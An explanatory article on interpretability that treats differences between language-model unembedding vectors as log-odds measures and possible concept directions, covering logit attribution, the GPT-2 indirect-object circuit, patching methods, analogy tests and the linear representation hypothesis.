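# Differences of unembedding vectors as concept directions in language models

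## How a language model scores the next word

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Its last step compares vectors, which are lists of numbers. One vector represents the text so far. Each word the model can produce also has a vector, called its unembedding vector, stored in a fixed table. The better a word's unembedding vector matches the vector for the text, the more probable the word.

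Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside language models, often subtract one unembedding vector from another. For example, subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives a vector that might plausibly have something to do with gender. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and in what sense, but the underlying arithmetic is undisputed and takes only a few lines.

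### From text to a context vector

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), a precise description of the architecture behind most current language models, compares ways of doing this on a sentence about a grandmother's apple pie. Splitting the sentence into characters gives 36 tokens. Splitting it into words gives only 7, but a list of all English words would be very long and still wouldn't cover new ones. The usual method is a compromise in which common words such as "is" have their own token and rarer words are split into segments such as "cious" or "pre".

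Subtracting one word's vector from another's is only straightforward when each word is a single token. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) used only single-token words to study Meta's LLaMA-2. Capitalization also matters, because "King" and "king" are different tokens with different vectors.

A language model first looks up a vector for each input token in a table called the input embedding matrix. This vector is the initial hidden state at that token's position, where a hidden state is the vector the model holds at one position and one layer. Each layer in turn adds its output to the hidden state, which is why many researchers call it the residual stream. The model uses the hidden state at the last position, after the last layer, to score the next word.

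One step remains before the comparison, the final normalisation. It divides the hidden state by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a number fixed in training, the gain. Llama and Qwen models use a version named RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2 and in the Pythia research models, also subtracts the average of the coordinates first and adds a learned bias at the end. What comes out is the context vector. (Park and colleagues call it the "embedding", which invites confusion with the input table.)

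Suppose a toy model has two coordinates instead of thousands, and its final hidden state is (2, 2). The root mean square of this state is 2, so dividing by it gives (1, 1), and multiplying by a gain of (1, 0.5) gives the context vector (1, 0.5). A hidden state of (6, 6) would give the same context vector, because the division removes the hidden state's length and keeps its direction.

### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

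The unembedding matrix, written W_U, holds one vector per token as a row. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and vectors of 768 to 8,192 coordinates. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, the matrix has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. To score a token, the model multiplies its row by the context vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. This sum is called the dot product, and it is the token's logit. Logits can be negative and have no natural unit.

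The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. With c for the context vector and u(a) for the unembedding vector of token a:

P(a) = exp(c · u(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(c · u(w)) over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

Now give the toy model a vocabulary of four words and the context vector (1, 0.5) from above.

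| Word | Unembedding vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, −1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.24 |
| queen | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.64 |
| man | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| woman | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.09 |

Every probability in the last column depends on every word in the vocabulary, because all four share the divisor Z. The ratio of two probabilities does not. Divide P(a) by P(b) and Z cancels:

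P(a) / P(b) = exp(c · u(a)) / exp(c · u(b))

Taking logarithms gives the log-odds of a against b:

log [P(a) / P(b)] = c · u(a) − c · u(b) = c · (u(a) − u(b))

The rest of the subject builds on this identity. The vector in the last bracket is the word-pair difference, and its dot product with the context vector is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gives the two words. The identity is exact and holds whatever the words mean.

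In the toy model, "queen" minus "king" is (0, 2), and its dot product with (1, 0.5) is 1. So "queen" is e, or about 2.72, times as probable as "king", which matches the table up to rounding. "Woman" minus "man" is also (0, 2), so "woman" is 2.72 times as probable as "man", though both are unlikely here. The example was chosen to make the two differences equal, and whether they are equal in a real model has to be tested.

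The identity gives the ratio of the two words' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Adding a fifth word with a logit of 4 cuts all four probabilities to about a quarter of their old values but leaves both ratios at 2.72. If the next word must be one of the two, the log-odds determine the probability of each. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", for example, the probability of "queen" is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. Park and colleagues state the result in this conditional form.

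Changing the context shows the same separation. If the context vector changes from (1, 0.5) to (−1, 0.5), as if the text had turned from royalty to ordinary people, "woman" becomes the most likely word at 0.64 and "king" falls to 0.03. Both gender ratios are still 2.72, because the gender differences have a zero in their first coordinate. The difference "king" minus "man" is (2, 0), so the log-odds of "king" over "man" go from 2 to −2.

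Some models depart from the plain formula. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes the soft cap in Gemma 2, a model family Google released in 2024. The cap replaces each logit l with 30 · tanh(l / 30), which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. This has little effect on small logits. In the toy model, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" would be 0.995 instead of 1. But two words with raw logits of 25 and 24 would end up only about 0.55 apart. The cap never reverses the order of two words, so the sign of the difference is still reliable in such a model, but its size is not.

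### Why only differences count

Adding the same vector s to every row of the unembedding matrix changes each logit by c · s. This amount varies with the context but is the same for every token, so the numerator and denominator of the softmax are both multiplied by exp(c · s). The factor cancels, leaving all probabilities unchanged in every context.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a short proof of the converse, that two lists of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by the same constant at every word. Equal probabilities have equal ratios, and equal ratios mean equal differences between logits, so one list must be the other plus a constant. The model's predictions therefore determine the differences between logits but not their overall level. As far as the output shows, an unembedding vector, such as the one for "queen", has meaning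 only relative to the vectors for other words. Park and colleagues make the same point geometrically by saying that the space of unembedding vectors has no fixed origin.

Adding the same vector to every word's unembedding vector can change the angles between them without changing the model's next-word probabilities. Angles are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the toy model, "man" (0, −1) and "woman" (0, 1) have a similarity of −1. If (10, 0) is added to all four words, these two become (10, −1) and (10, 1), and their similarity rises to 0.98, but the difference between them is still (0, 2).

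Real models do carry such a shift. Stollenwerk and colleagues recount earlier findings that trained output vectors spread fairly evenly around a centre, but that the centre lies away from zero, and that the cause is a detail of Adam, the standard training algorithm. Their remedy is to subtract the average output vector from every row after each training step, which alters neither the probabilities nor the training signal. They did it for numerical reasons, since computers round very large logits badly. For anyone measuring angles the same subtraction removes an artefact, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes it as a necessary step before rescaling GPT-2's unembedding vectors to equal length. Word-pair differences need no such treatment, because the shift cancels in the subtraction. (There are also linear transformations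 that leave all probabilities alone and do change the differences; they cause more trouble, and the choice of geometry turns on them.)

A more mundane ambiguity comes from the final normalisation. The gain multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a fixed number, and a dot product comes out the same whichever of its two vectors receives the multiplication. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's model Chinchilla, accordingly merges the gain into the matrix that follows it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes out the general case. With h for the final hidden state, g for the gain, b for the bias and σ for the size by which the normalisation divides, the logit of token t is

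u′(t) · h / σ + u(t) · b, where u′(t) = P(g ⊙ u(t)).

Here ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication, and P subtracts the average of the coordinates. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average and has no bias, so P is the identity and the second term is zero. In the toy model, folding the gain (1, 0.5) into "queen" gives (2, 0.5), and its dot product with the vector without the gain, (1, 1), is still 2.5.

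Folding the gain leaves the logits unchanged but can change the direction of the difference between two unembedding vectors. "Queen" minus "man" is (2, 2) before folding and (2, 1) after. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different angles for the same word pairs if only one of them folded the gain. The gender differences in the example keep their direction only because they lie along a single coordinate.

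The formula also shows that the output layer is not fully linear. The size σ depends on the hidden state, so a change to the hidden state moves the logits both directly and by changing σ. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, holds σ at its original value so that the effect on any pair's log-odds is again a dot product, then repeats the measurements with σ recomputed and finds that the main result still holds. Since σ is the same for all tokens, in an RMSNorm model it can strengthen or weaken a preference between two words but cannot reverse it. LayerNorm's bias, by contrast, adds a term u(t) · b that gives each token a fixed advantage or disadvantage in every context.

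### Input embeddings and tied models

Each token has an input embedding, which the model takes as input when the token occurs in the text, and an unembedding vector, which the model uses to score the token as a candidate for the next position. The log-odds identity concerns only the unembedding vector.

The distinction between input and output vectors has often been overlooked. The well-known sum in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" comes from earlier research on word embeddings. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) note that word2vec, a popular method of that period, learned both an input and an output vector for each word, but its users typically ignored the output vectors. Press and Wolf proposed using one table of vectors for both input and output, which is known as tying the embeddings. Tying improved the predictions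 of the recurrent networks they tested and removed many parameters.

GPT-2 ties its embeddings, as do many small models today, including Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 (*Kronecker Embeddings*, 2026). Most larger models keep separate embedding and unembedding tables. The Qwen3 family ties its embeddings in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more. One reason to keep two tables in larger models is that tying saves a smaller share of their parameters. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate that the two tables make up 73 per cent of the smallest Pythia model but only 9 per cent of the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

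When the input and output tables are separate, they end up quite different. Guha compared the input and output vectors of the same token in several untied models and found them largely at right angles. Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.012 in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model. The similarity rose to 0.574 after the best linear mapping from one table to the other, so the tables share some structure, but in different coordinates.

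Press and Wolf argued that a tied table should resemble an output table more than an input table. At each training step, only the current word's input vector changes, whereas every output vector changes a little, because every word is a candidate. A shared table therefore receives mostly output-type corrections. Lopardo and colleagues tested this on larger, more recent models. They mapped each table of the untied OLMo-1B onto the table of a tied version, and the output table came closer, with a similarity of 0.719 against 0.525 for the input table. In a tied model that they trained themselves, about 70 per cent of the training signal to the shared table came from the output side during the first thousand steps. As expected, multiplying the input side's signal by five made the table less similar to the untied output table, but only slightly, from 0.384 to 0.369. The OLMo comparison rests on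 one training run of each kind, on different versions of the training data, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the direction of the result agrees with what Press and Wolf saw in much older networks.

In GPT-2, "queen" minus "king" gives the same vector at the input and the output, and that vector looks more like an output vector than an input vector. In LLaMA-2, the subtraction gives a different vector at each end, so a result about one need not hold for the other.

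The effect of a word-pair difference on the output is thus exact and undisputed, but researchers disagree about how else to interpret it. Some, such as Xu, use it only to measure which of two words the model scores higher, such as "cup" or "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", and it need not represent anything. Park and colleagues take it to represent a concept, so that "queen" minus "king" points in the direction of gender, as should the difference between any two words that differ only in gender. Others consider word pairs a poor substitute for directions found in the model's hidden states. Guha recounts that researchers working on the model Claude 3 Sonnet extracted millions of such directions in 2024, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

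## The difference as a measure of preference between two words

Using a word-pair difference only as a measure of preference requires the fewest assumptions. The dot product of "queen" minus "king" with the context vector is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". It therefore measures how much more likely the model is to output "queen" than "king" after a given text, whether or not the difference vector has anything to do with gender. Researchers don't have to train anything, choose a geometry or find other word pairs whose differences point the same way. They can even use words that don't differ by an obvious concept, such as two first names. However, the result applies only to the model's output for those two words.

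### Why researchers track the difference

Suppose a task has one right and one wrong answer. A researcher could track the right answer's logit, its probability, or the difference between the two logits. The logit alone is a poor choice because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. A rising logit for "queen" may only mean that all logits have risen. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) reports such a shift in training runs of a one-billion-parameter model with no limit on its logits. The logits grew much larger with AdamW, a variant of the standard training algorithm, than with the alternative algorithms, and the growth was mainly a shift common to all tokens.

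A probability has a different drawback, because it depends on every other word in the vocabulary. The best-known example of using the difference to measure preference comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), a study of GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, since "Mary" is the indirect object of the last clause.

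Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On average, the logit of the right name was 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of prompts, but the average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, presumably because many other words can also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. This is probably lower than 99.3 per cent because the audit counts an answer as correct only if the right name has a higher logit than everything else in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

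The two measures gave different results in a control experiment by Wang and colleagues, who inserted a sentence that mentioned the wrong name once more. The probability of the right name rose from 0.49 to 0.59, but the logit difference barely changed, from 3.55 to 3.64. Most of the added probability therefore came from words other than the two names. Someone using the probability to study how the model tells Mary from John would have seen an improvement that had little to do with that question.

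Two words can have a large logit difference even when both are very unlikely, so researchers often report a probability as well.

The difference also has the advantage of being a linear function of the context vector. This means that researchers can split it, unlike a probability, into a sum with one term for each part of the model that contributed to the vector.

### Direct logit attribution, step by step

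Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads and an MLP. An attention head copies information from other positions in the text. It compares a query vector computed at the current position with a key vector computed at each earlier position. It then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query. An MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the hidden state, so the last hidden state is the sum of the input embedding and all these outputs.

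Direct logit attribution uses this sum to divide a logit difference among the components:

1. Write the last hidden state as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one term per component.
2. Run the model on the text and record σ, the size by which the final normalisation divides h. Treat σ as a fixed number from here on.
3. Take the word-pair difference with the gain folded in, and call it d.
4. Compute cₖ · d / σ for each component. This is the component's share of the log-odds.

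In a model with RMSNorm, the components' shares add up exactly to the log-odds. With LayerNorm, researchers also subtract the average coordinate of each component's output and add the fixed term from the bias.

The toy model from the previous section had a final hidden state of (2, 2), a σ of 2 and a gain of (1, 0.5). The unembedding vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" was (0, 2), or (0, 1) after folding in the gain. We assume here that the hidden state is the sum of an input embedding and the outputs of one attention head and one MLP.

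| Component | Output | Share of the log-odds of "queen" against "king" |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (1, −1) | −0.5 |
| Attention head | (0.5, 2.5) | 1.25 |
| MLP | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Sum | (2, 2) | 1 |

The total of 1 matches the log-odds found earlier. The attention head contributes most of the preference for "queen", while the input embedding raises the odds of "king".

Researchers also apply the method to single tokens, but then they have to account for the shared shift. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) subtract the average of all unembedding vectors from the vector of the token they study, so their "single" logit is still a difference between that token's logit and the average logit.

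### The heads behind the choice of "Mary"

Wang and colleagues used the logit difference to find which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads produce the preference for the right name. They started at the output and worked backwards with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt, but replaced what one head passed on to the output with what the same head produced for a prompt with three unrelated names. If the head contributed to the preference, the average logit difference fell.

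Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Three of them, which Wang and colleagues called name mover heads, raised it. On average, these heads gave 59 per cent of their attention to "Mary". To find out what the heads added to the hidden state, Wang and colleagues computed the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of each name. The more attention a head gave to a name, the larger the dot product for that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

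Wang and colleagues also checked whether the heads copied names in general. They simulated each head attending fully to a single name and converted its output into logits. The same name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads lowered the logits of the names they attended to. They speculated that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

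The name mover heads attend to "Mary" because of heads in earlier layers. Some of these detect that "John" has occurred twice. Four "S-inhibition heads" (S stands for the subject, "John") use this information to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". They strongly affect the preference by changing what later heads copy. Direct logit attribution largely misses such indirect effects because it measures only what a component adds to the final sum.

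The full explanation consisted of 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' outputs with averages, 87 per cent of the logit difference remained. They also used the explanation to find a way to confuse the model. GPT-2 small relied on "John" being the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" too. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit in 23 per cent of prompts. They never needed "Mary" minus "John" to represent anything, and the difference vector changed along with the names from prompt to prompt.

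### Contrastive explanations

The same subtraction can help show which input words influenced a prediction. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Standard methods often identify "from", the word just before the prediction, as the most important. "From" rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying".

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three standard methods to explain why a model predicts one word (the target) rather than another (the foil). In each method, they replaced the target's score with the target's score minus the foil's. One of the methods erases an input word and measures how far the target's score falls. The contrastive version subtracts the fall in the foil's score. Suppose the target is "barking" and the foil is "crying". Erasing "from"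 lowers both scores by 3, while erasing "dog" lowers the score of "barking" by 2 and that of "crying" by 0.5. The standard method gives "from" 3 and "dog" 2, so it ranks "from" first, while the contrastive version gives "from" 0 and "dog" 1.5. In the paper's own example, "dog" raised the model's preference for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" raised its preference for "barking" over "walking".

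The methods were tested on sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word is relevant to the prediction. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" is why the last word is "themselves" instead of "herself". For both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally ranked the relevant words higher than the standard versions did, and the standard versions sometimes did no better than random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction.

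The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with a standard gradient-based explanation and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, they were right only 52 per cent of the time with contrastive explanations, which is close to chance.

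Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by the input words that counted against them. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers", whereas the nearest neighbours of "she" in GPT-2's embedding table included pronouns of both genders. Comparing preferences can thus reveal something like a grammatical category without assuming that any vector represents it. Other groups were less informative, such as the one for "five", which consisted largely of very common words such as "the", "to" and "a".

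### Where the arithmetic stops being exact

The shares in direct logit attribution always add up to the log-odds, but a component's share is not the effect of removing it, partly because σ depends on all components together. Removing the attention head in the toy example changes the hidden state to (1.5, −0.5) and lowers σ from 2 to 1.12. The log-odds become −0.45, whereas subtracting the head's share of 1.25 from the total of 1 gives −0.25. Even a component with a share of zero can change the log-odds. For example, adding one that outputs (4, 0) raises σ from 2 to 4.47 and lowers the log-odds from 1 to 0.45.

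Wang and colleagues left the normalisation out of their dot products and noted that approximating it was complicated and gave similar results. Within a single prompt, every share has the same divisor, σ, so omitting it doesn't change their order.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) also gives direct evidence that the normalisation mostly changes the size of the log-odds and not the direction that determines them. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied tasks with two fixed answers in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each input, they computed the direction in which a small change to the last hidden state, before normalisation, alters the log-odds fastest. In the thirteen models that don't cap their logits, this direction was almost identical for all inputs in a task, with an agreement of at least 0.9996 on a scale where 1 means identical.

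The fourteenth model, Gemma 2, applies a soft cap to the final logits, 30 · tanh(z / 30), so the log-odds between two tokens depend on more than the difference between their raw logits. Raw logits of 20 and 10 become 17.5 and 9.6, which are 7.8 apart. Raw logits of 10 and 0 have the same raw difference, but they become 9.6 and 0, which are 9.6 apart. Adding the same amount to every token's raw logit therefore changes Gemma 2's output.

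The distortion affects typical logits as well as extreme ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the raw logits of the two answers were typically about 42 in size, or 1.4 times the cap of 30. The curve is so flat there that a small raw difference shrinks to about a fifth of its size. When they switched off the cap and changed nothing else, Gemma 2 behaved much more like the other models. Direct logit attribution can still divide the raw difference exactly, but the shares don't add up to the released model's log-odds.

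### When later heads delete an earlier head's output

A more serious problem affects models with and without a cap. Direct logit attribution treats each component's output as if it stayed in the hidden state until the end, but a later component may cancel it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) documented such a case in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, using GELU-4L, a four-layer research model with 512-coordinate hidden states. Because many components share the limited space of the hidden state, earlier researchers had suspected that models delete information that is no longer useful.

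Janiak and colleagues followed a component's output b through the layers by computing the projection ratio a · b / ‖b‖², where a is a later hidden state. A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing is left in its direction. They tracked the output of head 2 in layer 0, the model's first layer, on 300 samples of the training data. The ratio rose to about 1 when the head added its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

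Six of the eight heads in layer 2 produced outputs that pointed against the earlier head's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of it. Janiak and colleagues then tested whether this was a reaction to the earlier head or a coincidence. They subtracted the earlier head's output only from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values. The ratio after the layer 2 attention heads rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the deletion depended on the later heads receiving the earlier head's output.

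Direct logit attribution assigns the early head a share of the log-odds for output that later heads mostly delete, and it assigns those heads a share of the opposite sign for deleting it. Janiak and colleagues measured both shares for the model's two most likely next tokens at every position of 30 texts. The shares had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the later heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the early head's apparent contribution. The shares still add up to the correct total, but someone looking for the components behind a prediction would find a large positive contribution and several negative ones, even though their combined effect is small.

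To show how misleading direct logit attribution can be, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors aligned with the early head's output, and found " bottom", " State", " Church" and a double underscore. They then wrote a prompt for each that made it the most likely next token. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Direct logit attribution attributed part of this difference to the early head. But when they gave that head unrelated text as its input, its share stayed the same, both for this prompt and for the other three. The head favoured these tokens regardless of the text, so it could not have been using the prompt to predict them. When they repeated the test with the heads that had the largest shares on each prompt, those shares changed a great deal.

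This example comes from one head in one very small model, and Janiak and colleagues say more research is needed to learn how common such cases are. It shows that an exact division of the log-odds among components can be a poor guide to which components caused them. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over many prompts with different correct answers, which can cancel out spurious contributions, and combining attribution with causal interventions.

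### Interventions and indirect paths

The usual intervention is activation patching. Researchers run the model on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another input, and recompute everything that follows. Later attention heads respond to the replacement, so the change in the logit difference includes deletions and indirect effects.

Interventions can also mislead, by making important heads seem almost irrelevant. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over their role. Eight of these backup heads had the largest direct effects after the change. They suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

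Tanyel and Ayvaz found the opposite problem, an exaggerated effect, in methods that learn which part of the state to replace. A common method trains a direction so that copying a state's component along it from one input to another makes the model give the first input's answer. Across fourteen models and 90 tasks, the log-odds changed by a median of 2.34 times as much when they did this just before the output as when they replaced the entire input.

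Copying part of a change in the hidden state can affect the log-odds more than copying all of it, because the rest may have the opposite effect. Suppose replacing the input moves the hidden state by (1, 0), and the log-odds change by the dot product of this movement with (1, 1). The whole movement raises the log-odds by 1. Copying only its component along the direction halfway between the two vectors raises them by 1.21, because this leaves out a remainder that would have lowered them by 0.21. A method that rewards larger effects will find such a direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, its effect was within 3 per cent of that target at the median.

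The word-pair difference performed well in the same test without any training. In tasks with two fixed answers, copying the state along the direction that determines their log-odds reproduced the full effect almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.000 in the models without a cap. But that direction is specific to one pair of words. On the indirect-object task, a trained direction had 1.8 times the full effect when every prompt used the same two names, and 0.16 times when the prompts used 43 different pairs.

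Interventions also take a lot of computation, since each connection between two components requires its own run of the model. Chen and colleagues propose an attribution method that traces indirect paths after a single run. It starts with each component's direct share of the credit and passes it backwards. For an attention head, it divides the credit among the positions the head copied from, and then among the earlier components that contributed to the head's queries, keys and values. For an MLP, it divides the credit among the MLP's internal units, and then among the components that activated them. It stops when all the credit has reached the input words.

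In the best version, "Mary" or its equivalent received the most credit in 97 of 100 indirect-object prompts for GPT-2 small. In versions that traced only the keys, this happened in at most 21 prompts. Chen and colleagues also checked the three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had established by intervention. The expected earlier heads were among the 100 strongest contributors in at least 95 per cent of cases.

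They then traced the preference for the wrong name. The first "John" received 22 per cent of the positive credit and the second only 7 per cent, about as much as an unrelated name in the same place. This fits the earlier finding that repeating "John" counts against it. The same pattern appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, though the gap between the two mentions was much smaller in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the next smaller and next larger ones.

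In principle, this method should also reveal deletions like those in GELU-4L, since it would assign some of the later heads' negative credit to the head whose output they cancel. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the indirect-object task. They also ranked components by the total size of their credit, which favours early components that lie on many paths. To recover the known connections, they had to specify whether to look at queries, keys or values, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar task might not know. They present the method as a complement to interventions because it traces what the model computed for a given prompt but cannot show what it would have computed if a component had been different.

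## The difference as the direction of a concept

Park and colleagues hold that some differences between unembedding vectors can be reused across word pairs. In their view, for example, all pairs that differ only in gender share one direction. This is a stronger claim than saying that "Mary" minus "John" measures only how likely a model is to output one of those names rather than the other.

Their claim is one version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Researchers use the phrase for at least three claims: that word-pair differences are parallel, that a linear probe (a linear classifier applied to the model's vectors) can read a concept, and that adding a vector can change the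 concept. Park and colleagues start from parallel differences and derive the other two.

### Word analogies

The idea of parallel differences is older than today's language models. In 2013, the developers of word2vec used vector arithmetic to answer questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" They computed "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result, ignoring the three words in the question. If "king" minus "man" is roughly equal to "queen" minus "woman", the answer should be "queen".

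The standard benchmark, the Google analogy test, had 19,544 such questions. GloVe, a competing method from 2014, answered about 75 per cent of them correctly. However, the test covered only 14 types of relation, and more than half of its questions about meaning were about countries and their capitals.

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, therefore built a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. The relations are split equally among inflections (student, students), derivations (able, unable), dictionary relations such as synonyms (sofa, couch), and knowledge of the world (Athens, Greece). GloVe vectors they trained scored 80.4 per cent on the Google test but only 28.5 per cent on BATS.

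Questions about inflections were the easiest, and those about dictionary relations were among the hardest. The best of their other models, built from counts of neighbouring words, solved 77 per cent of the questions about capitals, 25 per cent of those about male and female words, and 3 per cent of those about parts of things, such as "car" and "engine".

A correct answer to an analogy question doesn't prove that the differences are parallel. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, recount an earlier finding that accuracy drops to about zero if the three question words are allowed as answers. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the last question word gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The subtraction contributes little in such cases because "bananas" is already close to "banana".

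Drozd and colleagues also tested directly for parallel differences, using a stricter method that picks the word whose difference from the last question word is closest in direction to the example pair's difference. With this method, GloVe's score on the Google test fell from 79.6 to 33.5 per cent.

One cause of such failures is that two words rarely differ in only one respect. "Queen" is also the name of a band, so it occurs in many texts where "king" does not. Drozd and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging the differences of many pairs, which raised GloVe's score on BATS from 28.1 to 34.4 per cent. They reached 47.7 per cent with word2vec vectors by looking for a word that was both similar to the question word and of the right type, such as a capital city. The vectors thus held information about many relations that didn't show up as a constant difference.

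### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues applied the idea to the unembedding vectors of language models. They define a concept as any factor that can change while everything else stays the same. For example, a writer can change the language of a text without changing its meaning, or change a man in the text to a woman without changing the language. In a talk on this work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch added that a concept in this sense only has to be something people can describe and vary, and needs no special status inside the model.

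More formally, a concept is a variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. It has two values in a fixed order, which Park and colleagues write as, for example, male⇒female. Two words that differ only in this variable, such as "king" and "queen", form a counterfactual pair. Park and colleagues assume that each word reveals the value of the concept, so that "king" always means male. This is a simplification, as the example of the band shows.

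A concept has an unembedding representation if there is a single vector g such that, for every counterfactual pair (y₀, y₁),

u(y₁) − u(y₀) = α · g, with α > 0.

The number α can vary from pair to pair while g stays fixed, so the differences can have different lengths but must all point in exactly the same direction. The requirement that α be positive rules out any pair whose difference points the opposite way. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which studies why such directions arise, uses the same definition.

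In the toy model from the first section, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" were both (0, 2). Suppose we add "actor" (1, −0.5) and "actress" (1, 0.5), whose difference is (0, 1). With g = (0, 1), α is 2 for the first two pairs and 1 for the new one. We could equally use (0, 5) as g, since only its direction matters.

### The measurement theorem

If such a vector exists, it also works as a linear probe. For a context vector c and any counterfactual pair,

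log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = c · (u(y₁) − u(y₀))

= α (c · g).

The first line is the log-odds identity, and the second substitutes the definition of g. A single number, c · g, therefore determines which word the model prefers in every pair, and α determines how strongly.

For the toy context vector (1, 0.5), c · g is 0.5. The log-odds of "queen" against "king", with α = 2, are again 1, and the log-odds of "actress" against "actor", with α = 1, are 0.5. If the next word is either "actor" or "actress", the probability of "actress" is therefore 0.62. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, uses the same formula to turn a dot product into a probability. Here the weights come from the model's output table, so no probe has to be trained.

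The proof is short because the definition assumes a lot. If the differences were exactly parallel, every text that made "queen" more likely than "king" would also make "woman" more likely than "man". But in chess, a player cannot sacrifice the king, so after "To win the game, he sacrificed his", "queen" should be much more likely than "king", while there is no reason to expect "woman" over "man". A model that predicts both correctly cannot have exactly parallel differences for these two pairs.

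The theorem covers reading a concept from a context vector, but not changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why these require different mathematical objects. Reading uses a probe, which assigns a number to each vector, while changing uses a displacement, which is a step from one vector to another. Computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length, but the two behave differently when the coordinates change. If we double the first coordinate of every context vector, the first coordinate of any displacement between them doubles too, but we have to halve a probe's first weight to keep its readings the same.

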